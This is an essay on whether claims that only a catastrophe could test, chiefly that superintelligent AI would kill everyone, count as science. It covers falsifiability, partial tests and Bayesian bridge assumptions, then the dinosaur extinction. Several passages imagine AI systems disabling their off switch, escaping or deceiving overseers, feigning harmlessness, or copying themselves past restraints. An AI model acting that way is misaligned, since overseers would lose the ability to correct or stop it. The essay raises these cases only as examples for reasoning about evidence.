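# Are hypotheses that only a catastrophe could settle unscientific?

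## The argument that an untestable danger is not a scientific claim

The best-known hypothesis that only a catastrophe could settle is that a sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if any company or group builds an artificial superintelligence, a machine smarter than any person, with anything like present techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Because they predict a specific result from a specific act, the obvious way to test the claim is to build such a machine and see what happens.

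Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state in *Extinction Risks from AI* that we should not test the hypothesis directly unless we are already confident that it is false. They take no side on whether it is false. Their condition rules out the test for people in real doubt, who have a great deal to learn from it, and allows it only for people who already feel sure that the machine is harmless and expect to learn little.

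Some critics conclude that such a claim is not scientific. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen called the position of those who fear AI "non-scientific and so extreme" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). But if a claim is unscientific because nobody can safely test it directly, the objection applies to much more than AI. Geologists study the extinction of the dinosaurs, and climate modellers study the smoke that a nuclear war would produce. Nobody can run either event as an experiment, yet few people deny that this research is science.

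### Hypotheses, predictions and tests

A hypothesis is a claim about the world that goes beyond what anyone has yet observed. A prediction is something observers should find if the hypothesis holds, and a test compares the prediction with what they do find. Karl Popper (1957), in the lecture *Science*, gives the example of Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that heavy bodies attract light. Light from a star that appears close to the sun should therefore bend on its way to the earth, making the star seem to have moved slightly away from the sun. The sun's glare normally hides such stars, but astronomers can photograph them during an eclipse, photograph the same constellation at night, and compare the distances on the two plates. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the shift. If the shift had been definitely absent, the theory would have been refuted, and this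 risk impressed Popper. A hypothesis that runs such a risk is falsifiable, meaning that at least one possible observation would rule it out, whether or not anyone can make that observation.

Demarcation is the attempt to distinguish science from non-science. Philosophers have proposed several criteria, and Popper's was falsifiability. He separated this question from whether a theory is true, since science is often wrong and a pseudo-scientific theory may happen to be right. He also did not think a theory was unimportant or meaningless just because it was unfalsifiable.

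Two kinds of test matter for claims about disasters. A decisive test would settle the claim, and it requires doing the thing said to be catastrophic and seeing what happens. A partial test examines one part of the claim, or a smaller or similar case, and provides evidence about the whole claim without settling it. Every partial test relies on a bridge assumption, which is that what it shows also holds for the full-scale case.

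Bridge assumptions can fail even where people understand the underlying science well. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the example of Mars Observer, a probe that NASA launched in September 1992 and lost eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess afterwards was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked through a valve, gathered in the feed lines during the weightless flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers can test a probe in a vacuum chamber and a centrifuge, but they cannot reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground.

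The assumption is even weaker when the thing being tested may behave differently once it has more power. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the hypothetical example of making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be safe as dictator of the country. Because the townspeople can still beat Bob up and deny him the job, his good behaviour among them is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

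### The objection in premises

With these terms in hand, the objection runs as follows:

1. A scientific claim must be testable.
2. The only decisive test of the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone is to build one and see.
3. A trial that no one may run, or that no one would survive to report, is no test.
4. Therefore the claim is not scientific.

Critics seldom state the argument this fully. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs opinions about AI risk as numbered arguments, attributes to Andreessen the premises that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation and that arguments for extinction by AI are unfalsifiable. That version doesn't explain why the claim would be untestable. Premises 2 and 3 of the full argument give a reason specific to catastrophes.

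As it stands, however, the argument is not valid. Premises 2 and 3 establish at most that nobody can use the decisive test, whereas premise 1 asks only that the claim be testable. To get from there to the conclusion the critic needs something more:

(D) A claim with no usable decisive test is not testable at all.

This is a very strong claim, because it makes partial tests worthless, however many there are and however well they agree. Not all the critics believe it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025), an essay published by the company Mechanize, attacks Yudkowsky and Soares for offering no testable theory, but adds that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. It asks for a theory that makes predictions about earlier and weaker systems. That is a request for partial tests, which makes no sense if (D) is true.

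A more modest version of (D), confined to AI, has better support. Kovarik and colleagues point out that even indirect evidence typically requires someone to build powerful AI, which raises the risk if there is one. They therefore ask whether theory could provide evidence instead. They give the analogy of a rocket aimed straight at the Moon, which one party argues will miss because the Moon will have moved. A model in which the Moon stands still is useless for judging that argument. Similarly, a model for judging the argument for extinction must include outcomes that represent extinction, let the AI modify or dismantle almost anything around it, and give it some way past its restraints, such as persuading people or copying itself. Each requirement makes the model harder to analyse, so the danger might be "invisible to existing scientific methods" whether or not it is real.

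That is a worry about how hard the work would be, and Kovarik and colleagues allow that the question may divide into sub-problems that simpler models can handle one at a time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides one route to extinction into five steps: harmful effects begin, they spread, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-wide disaster follows, and recovery fails. Each step needs its own argument, though, and evidence for one does not automatically support the whole route. For example, an experiment in which a machine evades its overseers would not show whether anyone could still stop it afterwards.

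So the disagreement about premise 2 is over how much people can learn from the partial tests. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, one reader quotes a complaint by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that Yudkowsky treats "there is one critical try" as if it meant "nothing can be learned before it". Another reader answers that the question was always whether people can learn *enough* before it. These are questions of degree, so a criterion that sorts claims into science and non-science is poorly suited to answering them.

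Other disasters challenge (D) more strongly than AI does. Geologists infer the extinction of the dinosaurs from the traces it left. Astronomers forecast an asteroid impact from parts of the process that they can study separately. Researchers look to smaller fires to learn about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. If any of these inquiries counts as science, (D) is false, though the bridge assumption may not be equally good in all of them.

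Reactor accidents bear on premise 1 instead. An estimate that a certain design will have one severe accident in a million years of operation is a factual claim, but no operating record is long enough to check it directly. Either the engineers who make such estimates are not doing science, or testability comes in degrees and the premise needs to be revised.

Premise 3 conflates a moral point, that no one may run the trial, with a point about evidence, that no one would survive to report the result. Whether anyone may run a decisive trial depends partly on the calculations and partial tests that come before it. Physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and decades later whether a particle collider might make a black hole that would consume the earth. In each case they argued on theoretical and other grounds that the disaster would not happen, and then the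 trials went ahead.

A participant in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts ordinary engineering, where people can learn from failures, with superintelligence, where "failure kills the observer". The claim that such a machine would kill everyone could still fail a test. If somebody builds the machine and people are still alive long afterwards, everybody can see that the claim is wrong, provided its defenders have said how long to wait. The test is unusual because no one could record the opposite result.

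### Four reasons why a test may be unavailable

Part of the objection's appeal comes from the word "untestable", which covers several quite different situations:

- No possible observation bears on the claim. Popper thought this of psychoanalysis, which could explain the man who drowns a child and the man who dies saving one with equal ease.
- The event is past. Nobody can send a second asteroid at the dinosaurs.
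- The trial is too large or too costly. To expect a single accident from a reactor that fails once in a million years, engineers would have to run a thousand reactors for a thousand years.
- The trial is too dangerous. Nobody may burn a hundred cities to find out how far the smoke cools the earth.

If Popper was right about psychoanalysis, it is the only one of these examples that is untestable because of a fault in the theory itself. The claims about asteroids, reactors and burning cities all make definite predictions, and the obstacles to testing them are timing, money or ethics. The four-step objection applies a label that suits theories compatible with any observation to a claim that is merely too dangerous to test.

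A critic may reply that the claim about superintelligence is also compatible with everything. Barnett and colleagues say roughly this. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have responded to each new piece of evidence by saying their theory always allowed for it, so the theory explains events afterwards but never predicts them. Whether or not this is fair, it is a different objection, because it would apply equally to a theory about something harmless. Settling it would require checking what the theory's defenders predicted and when, rather than debating which experiments people may run.

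### False, unscientific, or no guide to policy

Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares are mistaken, that their work is untestable in the way theology is, and that it is a poor basis for public policy. They distinguish the first charge from the second. They write that being wrong is normal in science, and that they would not call belief in a flat earth theological, because it at least starts from observations.

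Calling a claim false on the evidence is in some tension with calling it untestable, because evidence can only count against a claim it bears on. The two charges fit together if they concern different versions of the claim. For example, Popper said that Marxism's early predictions were testable and turned out false, and that its followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until nothing could refute it. A critic who makes both charges against the fear of AI has to say which version each charge concerns.

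"Untestable" is also different from "unsupported". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that were often unsubstantiated. This is a serious criticism of the papers, but a claim may lack evidence because nobody has done the work yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) reserves "unscientific" for what conflicts with science in some way, and uses "non-scientific" for whatever is not science, including metaphysics and religion. "Pseudoscientific" is narrower than either, and on the usual account applies only to a doctrine whose promoters pass it off as science. Even if every premise of the four-step objection were true, the objection would show only that the claim is non-scientific.

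The charge about policy does not depend on the other two. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs what it calls the Distraction Argument, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI does now. Such talk could distract people even if the danger were real and the evidence for it respectable. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy because their accuracy is so hard to estimate, and that governments should hesitate to spend public effort on risks that nobody can quantify. This argument also does not address whether the danger is real.

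Showing that a hypothesis is unscientific also does not settle what a government should do about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that preventive measures against environmental hazards may be legitimate when the evidence is valid but insufficient, and contrasts these with measures against an alleged hazard for which there is no valid evidence. A critic who argues on grounds of evidence that governments should ignore a possible catastrophe must therefore show that there is no valid evidence for it. This requires explaining what is wrong with the partial tests, because both kinds of hazard lack a decisive one.

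## What the main criteria of science say about a test no one may run

The four-step objection starts from the premise that a scientific claim must be testable. Philosophers have meant different things by "testable", and some deny that any such rule separates science from everything else. This section compares their views using one claim: if anyone builds this machine, nobody will be alive ten years later. The claim includes a deadline because without one, no number of years of survival could contradict it.

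### Verifiability in principle

In the 1920s and 1930s the logical positivists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna, held that a statement has factual meaning only if observation could verify it. Their British ally A. J. Ayer saw that this could not mean verification with whatever equipment people happen to have. In a passage that *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004) quotes, he considers the statement that there are mountains on the far side of the Moon. No rocket could take him there, but he knew what he would look for if he went, so the statement was verifiable in principle and therefore meaningful. (A Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959. On Ayer's view the statement had been in good order all along.)

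As with the claim about the mountains, we know what to look for to test the claim about the machine, which is whether any people are alive ten years after somebody builds it. Ayer's criterion doesn't require that anybody be left to verify the claim if it is true. He had given up requiring conclusive verification because no finite series of observations can verify even "all men are mortal", and asked only whether any observations would be relevant to a statement's truth or falsehood. Seeing survivors would be relevant, and so would the behaviour of smaller machines of the same kind.

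So the claim passes, but it is hard to find anything that fails. Ayer's first definition counted a sentence as meaningful if, together with some other premises, it implied an observation that those premises did not imply alone. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that any sentence meets this condition if one chooses the right premises. For example, "the Absolute is lazy", together with "if the Absolute is lazy, this is red", implies the observation "this is red". Ayer tightened the definition in 1946, but the logician Alonzo Church then showed that the new version still counted every sentence as meaningful.

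Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, drew a distinction that fits the machine better. He called a sentence confirmable if we know what would confirm it, and testable if we also know a method, such as an experiment, for getting the relevant observations. As long as nobody knows how to build the machine, the claim is confirmable but not testable. Once somebody does know, it becomes testable, even if everybody agrees that running the test would be monstrous, because Carnap's definition requires only that we know how to run it.

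### Popper's two senses of "falsifiable"

Critics who call such a claim unfalsifiable are using Popper's word, but the claim is falsifiable by his criterion. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, quoted at length in *Notes on Popper's Realism and The Aim Of Science*, he called falsifiability "a purely logical affair" and added that it "does not mean that a falsification can in practice be carried out". The claim about the machine is falsifiable because it rules out an observation that is easy to describe, such as a woman buying bread in Lisbon eleven years after somebody built the machine.

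Popper's criterion allows statements about particular events as well as general laws, so it doesn't exclude the claim for concerning a single event. This also answers the science writer Henry Gee's attack on historical science. Popper was not perfectly consistent, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a passage in which he says that yesterday's metaphysical idea can become tomorrow's testable theory, which suggests that falsifiability depends on what people can do. On that reading, the claim about the machine might not be science yet, but the reason would again be a lack of know-how.

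Popper thought that no scientific theory is falsifiable in another sense of the word, because nobody can conclusively prove a theory false. Somebody who believes that all swans are white can always dismiss a black one by saying that it isn't a swan, since swans are white by nature. To prevent this, Popper demanded that anyone who calls a theory scientific specify the conditions under which they would give it up. Suppose that somebody builds the machine and everyone is alive ten years later. A defender of the claim who then concludes that the machine cannot have been a superintelligence is doing the same thing as the person who dismisses the black swan. To satisfy Popper, the defender has to say beforehand which machines count as superintelligences.

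Popper also wanted theories to face severe tests, meaning serious attempts to refute them where they are most likely to fail, such as Eddington's eclipse expedition. Nobody has tested the whole claim about the machine this severely. On Popper's account, then, the claim is scientific but has not been corroborated by surviving such a test.

### The danger claim and the safety claim

The same test would settle the opposite claim, that the machine is safe and people will still be there in ten years. But people could only learn from the test that the danger claim was wrong, because nobody would be left to learn that the safety claim was wrong.

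The safety claim is still logically falsifiable, since an observer from elsewhere could find no one left on earth. But the method of trial and error loses its point. In *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)*, the philosopher of statistics Mayo (2018) quotes Popper's remark that this method gives us a chance to survive the loss of a bad hypothesis, whereas a dogmatic attitude would get rid of the hypothesis "by eliminating us". A direct test of the safety claim could eliminate even open-minded experimenters.

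Without the deadline, survival settles neither claim. "The machine will kill everyone eventually" is like "there is at least one red swan", which no finite list of swans can refute. "The machine will never kill everyone" is like "no swan is red", which no finite list can establish. (The swans also show that a claim can be falsifiable when its denial is not, a point that people arguing about AI have disputed.)

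This is a problem for assumption (D), that a claim with no usable decisive test is not testable. The danger claim and the safety claim share a decisive test, so under (D) neither is testable. A critic who uses (D) to dismiss the danger cannot also assure anyone that the machine is safe. The critic may reply that he asserts neither claim and is waiting for evidence. A bystander can consistently do that, but anyone about to build the machine is relying on the safety claim and needs grounds for it.

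### A "10% risk"

Many people who worry about such a machine make a weaker claim, such as that it would have a 10% chance of killing everyone. Neither outcome would refute this, because if the claim is true, everyone will probably survive but could still die.

Survival would also be weaker evidence than disaster. If a rival estimate put the risk at 1% instead of 10%, survival would have a probability of 0.99 under the rival and 0.90 under the original, so it would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1. Disaster would favour the higher estimate by a factor of ten, but nobody would survive to use that evidence.

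Popper thought people could falsify probability estimates, but only by finding reproducible deviations, as Mayo notes. One surprising event is not enough. Suppose people build one such machine after another, each with an independent 10% risk. The chance of surviving 29 in a row is 0.9 to the power of 29, or just under 5%, so a run of that length would begin to count against the estimate (ignoring the complication that only survivors could keep count). People could not correct an estimate that is too low in this way, because the first disaster would end the series.

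Critics can therefore challenge a 10% estimate for a single event mainly by challenging the reasoning behind it. Oddly, this means that Yudkowsky and Soares's flat prediction that everyone will die does better by Popper's criterion than the more cautious 10% estimate. Whether the estimate is right may be what the physicist Alvin Weinberg called a trans-scientific question, a question of fact that people can put to science but that science cannot answer.

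### Duhem's point and ad hoc excuses

The physicist Pierre Duhem observed that a hypothesis seldom implies a prediction by itself. It needs auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. To predict the path of Uranus from Newton's theory, astronomers had to assume that they knew of every large body nearby. When Uranus strayed from the predicted path, they rejected that assumption, worked out where an unknown planet would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted path, they again proposed an unknown planet, which they called Vulcan. No such planet existed, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

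A change is ad hoc if its only purpose is to save a hypothesis from a failed prediction and it has no new testable consequence. Proposing Neptune and Vulcan was not ad hoc, because astronomers could look for both planets. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper allowed scientists to respond to a failed prediction by changing an auxiliary assumption, provided that they aimed at new falsifiable predictions. Such a change can be legitimate and still be wrong, as the proposal of Vulcan was.

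Suppose a theory implies that a certain machine will try to escape its overseers, but the machine doesn't. A defender of the theory may reply that the machine was not capable enough. This is reasonable if the defender also says which ability was missing, how to measure it, and what a machine that has it will do. The reply is ad hoc if the defender simply raises the required level of ability whenever a new machine turns out to be harmless. The defender may also reply that the machine is only pretending to be harmless. This is acceptable if the defender can describe an observation that would distinguish a pretending machine from a harmless one.

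The same rule applies to people who say the machine is safe. If it tries to escape during a trial, they may object that the trial was artificial. That objection implies that the behaviour will disappear under realistic conditions, which somebody can check. A person who answers every bad result with a new complaint about the setting, and never offers anything to check, is protecting the safety claim ad hoc.

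The bridge assumption is itself an auxiliary assumption, so anyone who dislikes the result of any partial test can dismiss it by rejecting that assumption. But to be consistent, someone who discounts a bad result because small machines are a poor guide to large ones must also discount a good result from the same test.

### Lakatos and Mayo on earning confidence

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who began from Popper's ideas, found the purely logical criterion "rather stunning", because it lets a theory count as scientific with no evidence in its favour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed judging whole research programmes, each of which produces a series of theories. A programme is progressive if its new theories make surprising predictions that come true, and degenerating if people devise its theories only to fit known facts.

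By Lakatos's standard, the claim about the machine can be judged only as part of the theory it comes from. Its standing depends on whether that theory has made surprising predictions about weaker machines, and whether they came true. The answer would be the same even if no one ever ran the decisive test. Barnett and colleagues ask for something close to this. If they are right that the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares only explains events afterwards, it is in serious trouble by Lakatos's standard.

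It isn't always clear, however, which view a successful prediction supports. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely might also have predicted that machines would learn to deceive their overseers, in which case the prediction's success would favor neither view. The philosopher Daniel Rothbart held that a theory deserves testing only if it has testable implications that conflict with its rival's.

For Mayo, a claim has passed a severe test only if it would probably have failed had it been false. She calls agreement with a favoured theory "bad evidence, no test" when such agreement is easy to find. She endorses a rule from the committee that investigated Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist who published fictitious data: researchers must give facts that might refute their hypothesis at least as good a chance of emerging as facts that support it. A laboratory breaks this rule if it keeps redesigning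 a trial until the machine misbehaves, as does a company that keeps redesigning one until the machine behaves.

The danger claim as a whole has passed no severe test, though parts of it might pass one. Researchers could use a severe test to show that a small machine deceives its overseers, but this would support only the claim about the small machine. Extending that claim to a large machine would require separate evidence.

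One of Mayo's examples shows that a partial test can be informative when the direct test is ruled out. Kuru was a fatal brain disease among the Fore people of New Guinea, who caught it by eating the brains of dead relatives at funerals. Biologists then believed that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, the material of genes. Researchers could not deliberately infect people to test whether this was true of kuru. Stanley Prusiner, who studied the agents of kuru and related diseases, found protein in his preparations but no nucleic acid. He first thought he had made a mistake, but the result persisted, and experiments that transmitted disease to animals eventually supported it. It remains logically possible that nucleic acid is involved, but Mayo argues that continuing to defend the old belief would have prevented biologists from learning more about these diseases.

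### Laudan and Hansson on the label itself

In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, Laudan (1983) argued that philosophers should stop looking for a criterion of science. A useful criterion would have to fit the clear cases, be precise enough to apply, and show that science has better evidence than non-science. He thought no proposed criterion did all of this. Popper's criterion counts a crank as scientific if he names an observation that would change his mind, and Laudan's list of such cranks includes "the-world-is-about-to-enders".

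Laudan argued that degrees of testability cannot separate science from the claims of cranks, because Popper's account of them can compare two theories only when one implies the other. The account can rank versions of the danger claim. "Nobody will be alive in ten years" implies "nobody will be alive in a hundred years", so it is the more testable of the two. But the account cannot rank either claim against astrology or relativity. Even if it could, a more testable theory need not be more believable, since tests may show that it is false.

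Laudan would therefore ask how good the evidence for the claim about the machine is, not whether the claim is scientific. He regarded "unscientific" and "pseudo-science" as "hollow phrases" that have only emotional force.

Not all philosophers have followed him, and Pigliucci observes that they are still debating demarcation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to keep the word "pseudoscience", which is that it distinguishes doctrines with defences against correction from ordinary mistakes. A palaeontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's will probably change her mind when colleagues explain the error, whereas a typical creationist has ways of avoiding the counterarguments.

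Hansson (2025), in *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience*, distinguishes defining pseudoscience from diagnosing it. Most people know what a bacterial disease is, yet even a specialist may struggle to tell whether a given patient has one. Similarly, philosophers can define pseudoscience, but deciding whether a particular claim is an example usually takes expertise in its subject. Under Hansson's 2013 definition, a statement is pseudoscientific if it concerns a matter within the domains of science, is too unreliable to be trusted at all, and belongs to a doctrine whose main proponents present it as the most reliable knowledge available.

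The claim about the machine clearly meets the first condition, and its most confident advocates arguably meet the third. The diagnosis then depends on whether the claim is wholly unreliable. That is a question for people who know about such machines, and the lack of a safe decisive test does not settle it. An earlier list of warning signs by Hansson includes failing to test a theory "although it is possible to test it". Declining to risk everyone's life hardly counts as such a failure, but ignoring the partial tests that people can run would.

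### How much a partial test can tell

The Bayesian account of evidence expresses these judgements as numbers. One converts the initial probability of the hypothesis to odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the result. This ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

In an invented example, a laboratory builds a small version of the machine and gives it a chance to disable its own off switch. The hypothesis is that the full machine would kill everyone. The bridge assumption is that the small machine's behaviour is a guide to the full machine's, and b is the probability that this assumption holds. If it holds, the small machine disables the switch with probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the assumption fails, the small machine's behaviour is not evidence about the hypothesis,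 and the probability is 0.3 either way.

Suppose the small machine disables the switch. With b at 0.9, this result has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.75, if the hypothesis is true, and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.21, if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.75 divided by 0.21, or about 3.6. Someone who gave the hypothesis a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, moves to odds of 3.6 to 9, or about 28%. With b at 0.2, the two probabilities are 0.40 and 0.28, the ratio is only about 1.4, and the same person moves to about 14%.

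If the small machine instead leaves the switch alone, the 10% falls to about 3% when b is 0.9 and to about 8% when b is 0.2.

The laboratory might now repeat the test until it knows exactly how the small machine behaves. If the bridge holds, the probabilities of the bad result become 1 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. If the bridge fails, both stay at 0.3, because the small machine's fixed behavior is still irrelevant.

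| Probability of the bridge (b) | Test | Likelihood ratio of a bad result | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | noisy | 3.6 | 28% |
| 0.9 | noise-free | 31 | 78% |
| 0.2 | noisy | 1.4 | 14% |
| 0.2 | noise-free | 1.8 | 17% |

Repeating a test removes the noise but not the doubt about the bridge. This helps a lot when the bridge is strong, but even a noise-free test barely changes anyone's mind when the bridge is weak. A second test that relies on a different bridge can do more than repetition. Two noise-free tests, each with b at 0.2 and with nothing in common that could make both bridges fail together, have a combined ratio of about 3.4, which raises the 10% to 27%.

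The same arithmetic shows what Duhem's point means for someone who is already nearly sure of the hypothesis. Suppose a person is 95% sure of the hypothesis and 90% sure of the bridge, then learns from a single noisy test that the small machine left the switch alone. This person should put part of the blame on the auxiliary assumption, raising the chance that the bridge has failed from 10% to about 25%. But confidence in the hypothesis should also fall, to about 86%.

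Assumption (D) amounts to setting b to zero for every partial test. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so no result changes the probability of the hypothesis. This might be true of a particular test, but anyone who assumes it has to explain why the small case is irrelevant to the large one.

All of this depends on having a figure for b, and it is not clear where to get one. Mayo rejects using probability to measure belief, and would presumably say that inventing a number for the bridge is no substitute for testing it. Engineers can sometimes test the bridge by checking whether results from small systems held up in medium-sized ones, but this leaves the last step to full size unchecked.

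### The best case against such claims

None of these criteria supports the four-step objection, but a critic can use them to build a better one. The logical test is easy to pass, and even a street preacher who names a date for the end of the world passes it. General relativity earned its standing by surviving a test it could easily have failed, and the claim that the machine would kill everyone has survived no such test. The partial tests all rely on bridges, and if the bridges are weak, repeating the tests will not help much. So nobody should be confident that the machine would kill everyone, and those who treat it as nearly certain are going well beyond their evidence.

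This is a good argument against near-certainty, but it does not justify confidence in the opposite claim, because the safety claim has not passed a severe test either. If the bridges are weak, the partial tests give people little reason to change their initial estimates. Someone who started at 10% is still near 10%, which most people would find alarming, and someone who started at one in a million is still near that. They then disagree about where the initial estimates came from, and calling the claim unscientific does not resolve that disagreement.

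## The extinction of the dinosaurs: testing an event that cannot be repeated

Nobody can rerun the event that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. In 1999 Henry Gee, an editor at the journal *Nature*, wrote that hypotheses about the remote past "can never be tested by experiment, and so they are unscientific", and that "no science can ever be historical". If he is right, continental drift and the big bang are unscientific too. His argument is assumption (D) applied to the past, with "decisive test" narrowed to "experiment".

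The philosopher Carol Cleland (2001), in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*, replied that such charges rest on a mistaken picture of experiments, in which a single failed prediction refutes a hypothesis. As Duhem pointed out, the fault may instead lie in an auxiliary assumption. After a failure, experimenters repeat the test under varied conditions to check for a false negative, which a faulty instrument or a contaminated sample could cause. They do much the same after a success to check for a false positive. This takes a long series of experiments.

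An experiment may settle little if scientists cannot follow it with others. *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (Cleland, 2002) gives the example of the Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976. One of their experiments added a radioactively labelled nutrient solution to Martian soil, and the soil gave off radioactive carbon dioxide, as soil containing microbes would on Earth. Heating the soil to 160°C for three hours stopped the reaction, which also pointed to microbes. But a second dose of nutrients produced no new burst of gas. Nobody had expected this combination of results, and the landers could not run the further experiments that might have explained it. Most scientists came to attribute the results to an oxidising chemical in the soil, while two of the original investigators continued to insist that they had found life.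 Geologists have reached far more agreement about the extinction of the dinosaurs without any experiment on the event itself.

### Iridium, quartz and a crater

Before 1980 there were many explanations for the extinction of the dinosaurs, including disease, climate change, volcanoes and an asteroid. A thin layer of clay separates the rocks of the Cretaceous, the dinosaurs' last period, from those of the next period, the Paleogene. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported that this clay contained about ten parts per billion of iridium, against a background level of about 0.3. Iridium is rare in the earth's crust but more common in asteroids and in the mantle beneath the crust. As Cleland explains, that left two plausible sources, an asteroid or eruptions of material from the mantle.

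The iridium in the clay did not rule out other explanations, since a plague could have killed the dinosaurs at about the time an asteroid happened to hit. But a plague would not account for the iridium, so anyone who favoured it needed a separate explanation for that.

In 1984 another team found extensive deposits of shocked quartz in the same layer. Shocked quartz has microscopic deformations that form under very high pressure. Researchers soon established that volcanoes do not produce it, and that on Earth it occurs only in impact craters and at the sites of nuclear explosions. This ruled out eruptions as the source of the clay layer, though they could still have killed the dinosaurs. The finding convinced most geologists that there had been an impact.

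They then looked for a crater of the right size and age, and eventually found Chicxulub, which is about 200 kilometres across and lies partly under Mexico's Yucatán peninsula. They generally admitted that failing to find a crater would have been only weak evidence against an impact, because an asteroid that fell in deep ocean might have left a crater that geological activity has since destroyed.

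Finding a matching crater can raise the probability of an impact much more than failing to find one lowers it, as some invented figures show. Suppose geologists have a 30% chance of finding a matching crater if there was an impact, and a 1% chance of finding one that matches by coincidence if there was not. Finding the crater multiplies the odds of an impact by 30. Not finding it multiplies them by 0.70 divided by 0.99, or about 0.7. Someone who initially thought an impact 50% likely would raise that to 97% after a success but lower it only to 41% after a failure. Popper might not have been impressed, since a failure could not have refuted the hypothesis. By Mayo's standard, however, the hypothesis passed a severe test, because it would very probably have failed had it been false.

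The clay also contains soot at tens of thousands of times its normal level and tiny glass droplets, which probably formed when molten rock splashed into the air and cooled. Geologists first documented the iridium in Italy, Denmark and New Zealand, and *Unraveling the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary event across the Gulf of Mexico* describes the layer as global, so a local accident cannot explain it. Cleland argues that geologists would have had excellent grounds for believing in the impact even without the iridium. The inferences from the iridium and from the damaged crystals rely on different bridge assumptions, so a mistake about one would not undermine the other.

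### Why the extinction needed its own evidence

Palaeontologists were more sceptical than geologists, and many agreed that an asteroid had struck but doubted that it had killed the dinosaurs. Their doubt was reasonable because the iridium, the quartz and the crater would all look the same if the dinosaurs had died out 300,000 years before the impact or 300,000 years after it. These traces therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence about the cause of the extinction until somebody could show that the timing matched.

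If the impact was responsible, the extinction had to be worldwide and, by geological standards, instantaneous. The fossil evidence available at the time was too coarse to show whether species all vanished within a few years or disappeared one by one over 10,000 to perhaps 500,000 years.

The palaeontologist Peter Ward therefore studied ammonites, shelled relatives of the squid whose fossils are much more plentiful than those of dinosaurs. At first, on the Spanish coast of the Bay of Biscay, he found that the ammonites disappeared about ten metres below the boundary, which he took to mean that they had died out tens of thousands of years too early for the impact to have killed them (Turner 2013, *Historical geology*). But a little farther north, across the French border, he found that they persisted right up to the boundary and then suddenly vanished.

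A defender of the impact could have dismissed the Spanish result by saying that the fossil record there was incomplete, which would have been ad hoc without further testing. But this explanation implied that ammonites should reach the boundary in other rocks of the same age. That could be checked, and Ward found that they did at his French sites. Later studies of fossil plants indicated the same speed and timing for the extinction as his ammonite finds.

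### The volcanic explanation today

Volcanic eruptions remain the main rival to the impact explanation. Around the time of the extinction, eruptions in India formed the Deccan Traps, a huge area of lava that is still kilometres thick. According to Science News' *Dueling dates for a huge eruption reignite the debate over dinosaurs' death*, this is the only known mass extinction that coincides with both a giant impact and giant eruptions. Past extinctions alone would favour the volcanic explanation, since *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability* attributes most mass extinctions of the past 540 million years to large volcanic provinces.

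"Coincides" is imprecise here, however. In the early 2000s the two main methods of dating the lava could disagree by a few per cent, or millions of years for lava this old, so nobody could use them to time the eruptions relative to the impact. By 2019 the methods agreed much better. National Geographic (2019) reported that two teams dated the start of the eruptions to about 400,000 years before the impact and the end to about 600,000 years after the Cretaceous ended, with at least half of the lava erupting after the impact.

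More recently, researchers have studied how the earlier eruptions affected the climate. When fresh basalt weathers, it changes the mix of osmium isotopes in seawater, and sediments on the sea floor preserve the change. Westerhold, Dallanave and colleagues (2025), in *Earth orbital rhythms links timing of Deccan trap volcanism phases*, measured osmium in cores from the Atlantic and the Pacific. They dated the cores by counting back 85 climate cycles of about 20,000 years each, caused by a slow wobble of the earth's axis. They found two major volcanic phases, 66.49 and 66.28 million years ago. The deep sea warmed by at most 1°C in the first phase and by 3 to 4°C in the second. The second warming peaked 66.19 million years ago, and the deep sea then slowly cooled to its earlier temperature just before the boundary.

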